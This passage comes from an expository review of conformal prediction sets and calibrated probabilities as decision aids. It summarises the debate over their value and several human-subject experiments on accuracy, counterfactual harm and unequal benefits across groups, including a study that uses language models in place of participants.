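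Hullman agrees that the distribution changes, but replies that at any given time there is still a model and a decision to make. It is an open question how much a set helps once its guarantee no longer quite holds, but the same is true of other measures of uncertainty. Calibrated probabilities of returning to hospital, for example, would also be too high after the extra care began. The objection is therefore a reason to monitor and recalibrate both formats, and doesn't favour either. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, propose a version of the method for cases where people change their behaviour in response to the predictions.

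Recht's third objection is that many decisions can be corrected later. He argues that with several chances to do so, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct", and that single predictions followed by further action are nearly optimal. In the treatment example, suppose that untreated patients come back after a week, and that B then costs 1.5 in total instead of 4. Treating at once is better only if the probability of B exceeds 1/1.5, or 0.67, so the doctor can wait with both patients. If B costs 3 after a week, the threshold is 0.33 and the second patient needs treatment now. Being able to correct a mistake changes the costs, but the probability becomes irrelevant only if late treatment costs no more than early treatment.

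Hullman replies that a set might prompt a hurried doctor to consider a disease that a single prediction would have left out, even if the doctor can revise the treatment later. It might also distract the doctor with diseases the patient doesn't have. Only trials with people can show which effect is stronger. In *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman adds that any measure of uncertainty is incomplete but often more useful than a single estimate.

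Readers of the first post raised two more objections to Recht's last claim. One wrote that a wrong diagnosis usually leaves the doctor with worse options than at the start. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave the example of a candidate predicted to get 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The single prediction is that the candidate loses, but the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning. Gelman thinks single predictions may be enough for a long series of small decisions, but not for one large decision that is hard to reverse.

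### Which goals and costs favour each format

Calibrated probabilities are better when the losses are known, the average result matters, and the model has enough data to estimate the probabilities that affect the decision. Many routine decisions meet these conditions, such as whether to send a reminder to a patient who may miss an appointment. Probabilities are also better when several users have different losses or the losses may change after training.

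Sets suit a user who has to keep a promise about individual outcomes, for instance that a robot will keep a safe distance on at least 99% of its trips. If losses on the other 1% could be large enough to matter, the user needs a rule that also counts losses outside the set. Sets are also useful as shortlists. A botanist with a specimen and 1,000 possible species can check three candidates directly, and may not need accurate probabilities for all 1,000.

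Rare but very harmful mistakes are difficult to handle with either prediction sets or probabilities. If missing B does 1,000 times as much harm as treating it, the doctor should treat whenever its probability exceeds 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that patients in some range of scores are below this threshold, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients in that range without a single case of B. A conformal predictor needs at least 999 calibration cases before it can exclude anything at α = 0.001, and its guarantee would still hold only on average over all patients.

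When decisions come in a long sequence and their losses are soon visible, the user may need neither prediction sets nor probabilities. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) controls the risk of the decisions directly instead of first building prediction sets. For example, a robot could keep a larger distance from people after a near miss and slowly reduce it while all goes well. Kiyani and colleagues point out that this method requires the possible policies to differ only in a single number, such as the distance. The method therefore doesn't help a doctor who must choose between antibiotics, quarantine and another test.

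## Experiments with people who were shown prediction sets

A person shown a prediction set usually has to choose one answer, and may choose a wrong one even when the set contains the right one. People's accuracy when using sets therefore doesn't depend on coverage alone. Several experiments have measured this accuracy with participants from Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research.

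### Conformal sets and lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, randomly assigned 450 people to nine groups of 50, three for each of three tasks. For each task, one group got no help, one saw the model's three most probable labels, and one saw a conformal set built with RAPS. The researchers preregistered the study but later replaced one data set and used a simpler statistical test than planned.

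In the image task, participants saw a photo of an everyday object, taken from an awkward angle, for 0.22 seconds and chose from 20 labels. In the two text tasks, participants named the emotion in a Reddit comment (ten labels) or identified what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as an athlete or a political party (20 labels). Each person answered 100 image questions or 50 text questions.

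Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the lists of three missed the true label in the calibration data and used that error rate as α, so that the lists and the prediction sets would have about the same coverage. Participants saw the coverage but no probabilities, and they could choose labels outside the list or set. The effect sizes in the table are differences in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among participants.

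| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.065 | 0.085 | 0.021 |
| Mean labels per conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect of lists of three, compared with no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effect of conformal sets, compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of conformal sets, compared with lists of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

All these effects were statistically significant except the effect of the lists in the image task. In the emotion task, mean accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three.

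The conformal sets were smaller on average than the lists, and their size showed how uncertain the model was. The trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages. People gained most from conformal sets that contained a single label. In a follow-up, 50 new participants did the emotion task with larger conformal sets, which averaged 2.77 labels. Their accuracy was 56.9%, 2.2 percentage points lower than that of the earlier group shown smaller conformal sets. This difference could be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of more than one point. At any given set size, the two groups did about equally well, but the second group saw fewer single-label sets.

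The effect on speed was less consistent. People classified names clearly faster with conformal sets than with either alternative. None of the other differences was significant, and in the emotion task people without help were fastest on average.

In two of the tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. Its top label was right for 67.2% of the emotions and 91.1% of the names. With the objects, even people without help beat the model's 83.3%. But for objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help.

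### Sets, single answers and ranked lists with scores

The lists of three did not show how confident the model was in each label. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with displays that included the model's softmax scores. They divided 600 people in the United States equally among four displays: no predictions, the top label with its score, the top ten labels with their scores, and a RAPS set at α = 0.05. The RAPS set listed labels in order of the model's confidence, without scores.

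Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet and could search all 1,000 labels. Participants earned $4 plus 25 cents for each correct answer. Four of the photographs were ordinary. The other twelve had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, so the coverage guarantee did not apply to them.

Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the prediction sets. Accuracy differed greatly between types of photograph. In the table, "easy" means that the model gave the true label a fairly high probability. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model of the answers.

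| Photographs | Mean set size | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 5.0 or 28.1 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

With the easy photographs, people who saw prediction sets were less accurate than those who saw only the model's top label. The top label was always right, so any further labels could only distract. With hard ordinary photographs, accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the average set grew from 8 labels to about 52.

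Sets did best on the hard distorted photographs, largely because they contained the true label much more often. They included it for 90% of these photographs, compared with 60% for the top ten in the third row and 20% in the fourth. (Zhang and colleagues mention that coverage was closer to 80% for other selections of distorted photographs.) By contrast, the trial by Cresswell and colleagues held coverage roughly equal.

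People without predictions got 23.6% of the photographs in the third row right and 52.2% of those in the fourth. For the fourth row, the sets did not improve people's accuracy, and the other two displays lowered it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases, although a system would first have to recognise them.

When people who were shown prediction sets gave wrong answers for ordinary photographs, the set included the right label 60% of the time. About 39% of the participants who were shown sets said they looked at the set first and then assessed its labels, while about 23% said they formed their own guess and then checked whether the set agreed. Hullman and colleagues describe the first approach as using the set to narrow the options and the second as using it to verify a judgement. A set that omits the right label does more harm in the first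 case, because the person may never consider that label.

The experiment doesn't show whether sets are better than calibrated probabilities, because participants saw raw softmax scores, which were especially unreliable for the hard, distorted photographs. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with recalibrated scores to future work.

Participants also said how much of their earnings they would pay to keep the same display for another 16 photographs. The average answers ranged from $1.70 to $1.84, but the displays had raised average earnings by only 86 to 98 cents, so the amount people would pay for a display is a poor measure of how much it helps them.

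### Restricting the choice to the set

In both experiments, people could reject the set and choose another label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a strict system that offered only the labels in the set and a lenient one that added an "Other" option, which let people pick any other label. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about noisy photographs in 16 categories, such as chairs, clocks and boats. If a set was empty, both systems offered all 16 labels.

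People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive value of α. This is surprising, because people with the lenient version could have made the same choices and also picked an answer outside the set when the set didn't contain the right one. The result suggests that they often picked an answer outside the set when they should have picked one inside it. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%.

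Under the strict system, accuracy equals the coverage of the sets multiplied by how often people choose correctly when the set contains the true label. A smaller α raises coverage but makes the choice harder because the sets are larger. Suppose people choose correctly from sets containing the true label 80% of the time when coverage is 99%, 95% of the time when it is 90%, and 99% of the time when it is 70%. Their overall accuracy is then about 79%, 86% and 69%, so 90% coverage is the best of the three. The best α depends on how well people choose, not on how many errors the user would accept from the sets themselves, so a more skilled group may do better with larger sets.

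To find the best α, the system has to try different values on real people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 120 calibration images, so there were only 120 thresholds to compare, but testing each one separately would still take many answers. To reduce that number, they assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, and that someone who overlooks the right label in a set would also have overlooked it in any larger one.

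One answer then determines the outcome for many thresholds. Suppose a person picks the right label from a set of five. For every larger α, they would have been right if the set still contained the label and wrong if it did not. If they had overlooked the label, they would also have been wrong for every smaller α. The method always tests the middle threshold of those still undetermined, so it needs about seven answers instead of 120. It repeats this for many photographs and drops thresholds that are clearly worse than others.

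Nobody can check the assumption directly, because seeing a photograph once could affect a person's answer the second time. On average, people did choose more accurately from smaller sets, except with very easy photographs. In the experiment, the method also found a better α than an earlier method that relied on a mathematical model of how experts choose.

A serious drawback of the strict system is that the person is certain to be wrong when the set omits the true label, even if they would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this loss of a right answer counterfactual harm. For example, a person might get 76 of 100 photographs right alone and 85 with the system. That gain of nine could consist of 14 mistakes corrected and five right answers lost, which in medical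 diagnosis would mean five patients who were better off without the system.

Straitouri and colleagues propose a way to keep the frequency of such harm below a limit the user chooses. They use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that can limit the average of losses besides missing the true label. They found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in people's answers from two studies, so the α that gives the highest accuracy may cause harm too often to be acceptable.

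### Several experts

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends the strict system to a group of experts. For each case, the method selects some of the experts, who choose from the conformal set and typically decide by majority vote. The method requires a record of how often each expert confuses each label with the others.

The method starts from each expert's unaided answer and drops the experts whose answer is outside the set. It then uses the records to find the label in the set that best explains the remaining answers, and keeps only the experts whose answer would be more likely than not if this label were correct.

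Paat and Shen tested the method in a simulation using labels that people had given two collections of images in earlier studies. The method was more accurate than choosing experts at random or choosing those who agreed with the majority. The simulation had no new participants, so the method had to assume how experts would respond to a set. Suppose that an expert who sees a cat says "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "deer" 10%. If the set is {cat, deer}, the method assumes that the expert will say "cat" 60/70 of the time, or 86%. It also assumes that experts make mistakes independently, although a blurred photograph may well mislead all of them.

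The theoretical argument for using sets is weaker than the simulation because it assumes α = 0, and at that level a conformal set contains every label and so doesn't help the experts.

### Equal coverage and unequal benefits

Separate thresholds for each group equalise coverage but usually make set sizes less equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how this affects people's decisions about the groups. They recruited 600 people for three tasks with 50 questions each:

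- **Photographs:** choose a person's occupation from 20 options after seeing a photograph for one second. The groups were the apparent ages of the people in the photographs (younger, middle, older or unknown).
- **Biographies:** choose a person's occupation from ten options after reading a short biography. The groups were women and men.
- **Speech:** choose which of eight emotions an actor is expressing. The groups were again women and men.

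In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw sets made with a single threshold, and 50 saw sets made with a separate threshold for each group. The last 50 saw sets from a non-conformal method that fixes the average number of labels. All the sets had a target coverage of 90%.

The study measured each group's benefit by comparing the odds of a correct answer with and without help. In the photograph task, separate thresholds raised these odds by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people. The measure of unevenness is the ratio of 1.37 to 0.91, or about 1.51. A ratio of 1 would mean that all groups benefited equally.

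| Task and thresholds | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in mean set size | Unevenness of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, single | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs, by group | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies, single | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies, by group | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Speech, single | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
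| Speech, by group | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

In every task, using a separate threshold for each group made coverage more equal but the benefits less equal. This is probably because people choose better from small sets, and the groups that were harder for the model to classify now had larger ones. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set size, or the share of sets that contain a single label, instead of coverage.

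The evidence for the harm is consistent but not very precise. The unevenness ratio compares the most and least improved groups, so chance differences push it above 1 even if all groups benefit equally. The study reports the ratio as a description of the data, not a significance test. The 9% fall for older people was not statistically significant.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. In the biography task, the sets with a fixed average number of labels differed in size by only 0.01 labels between women's and men's biographies. Yet they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.91 for women's biographies and by 1.42 for men's, a ratio of about 1.34. Equal set sizes therefore don't ensure equal benefits. They also leave the harder group with lower coverage, which matters more if people aren't allowed to choose a label outside the set.

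### Language models in place of participants

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, re-examined these findings with language models in place of people. Two of its authors had also worked on the earlier study. For each question, a language model received the task, the prediction set and its stated coverage, and chose an answer. Collecting 60,000 answers this way can cost as little as $1, whereas participants in the earlier study received £1,500 in total for 30,000 answers.

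The table compares the results with those from people. It shows how much more the odds of a correct answer improved for the group that improved most than for the group that improved least, so 0% means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | People, single threshold | People, by group | Language models, single threshold | Language models, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
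| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Speech | 1.0% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Separate thresholds again led to less equal benefits in all three tasks. But two unrelated measures would give the same order in all three tasks one time in eight by chance, and the effects differ greatly in size. Liu and colleagues present the language models as a cheap first test to help researchers decide which trials to run with people.

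They also added three more conformal methods and a fourth task, predicting income brackets for different racial groups. In each of the four tasks, benefits tended to be less equal with methods that had more equal coverage, and more equal with methods that had more equal set sizes. Each of these trends is based on only five methods, which also differ in other ways.

Liu and colleagues favour a method that groups *labels* of similar difficulty and finds a threshold for each group, without using race, age or gender. It had fairly equal benefits and a good improvement in accuracy. A method that directly limits the size of the sets had the most equal benefits for photographs and biographies, but it improved accuracy less. Its sets were also larger on average, with 3.50 labels for photographs compared with 2.62 for a single threshold.

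### Rewards, feedback and the cost of mistakes

All these experiments measure how often people choose the correct label. Hullman and colleagues object that this is a weak measure of a good decision. A doctor may rightly conclude from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, and the patient may still have psoriasis. Such bad luck averages out over many cases. But accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, even though missing a melanoma is much more dangerous than missing psoriasis.

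The payments had the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues' participants earned 25 cents for each right answer, whichever label they had missed, so choosing the most probable label was always the best strategy. They had no reason to worry about an unlikely but dangerous label in the set. Checking for such labels is one of the main uses doctors have in mind. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out critical conditions before a risky treatment and to decide which patients should stay in hospital, neither of which requires picking a single label.

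The participants also had better feedback than many professionals. In both studies by Cresswell and colleagues, they did 20 practice questions and saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. In the 2024 trial with lists of three, people chose from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time, close to the stated coverage in each task.

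Professionals may benefit more from prediction sets because they can have information that the model lacks. In these tasks, people saw little or nothing that the model did not also receive. Hullman and colleagues point out that statistical models tend to outperform people under these conditions, which fits the results for emotions and names. A doctor who sees a rash that isn't in the record could use it to choose between the diseases in a set or to reject the whole set. A system that accepts only answers from the set would prevent the doctor from rejecting it, so the advantage of such a system among Prolific participants may not carry over to a hospital.
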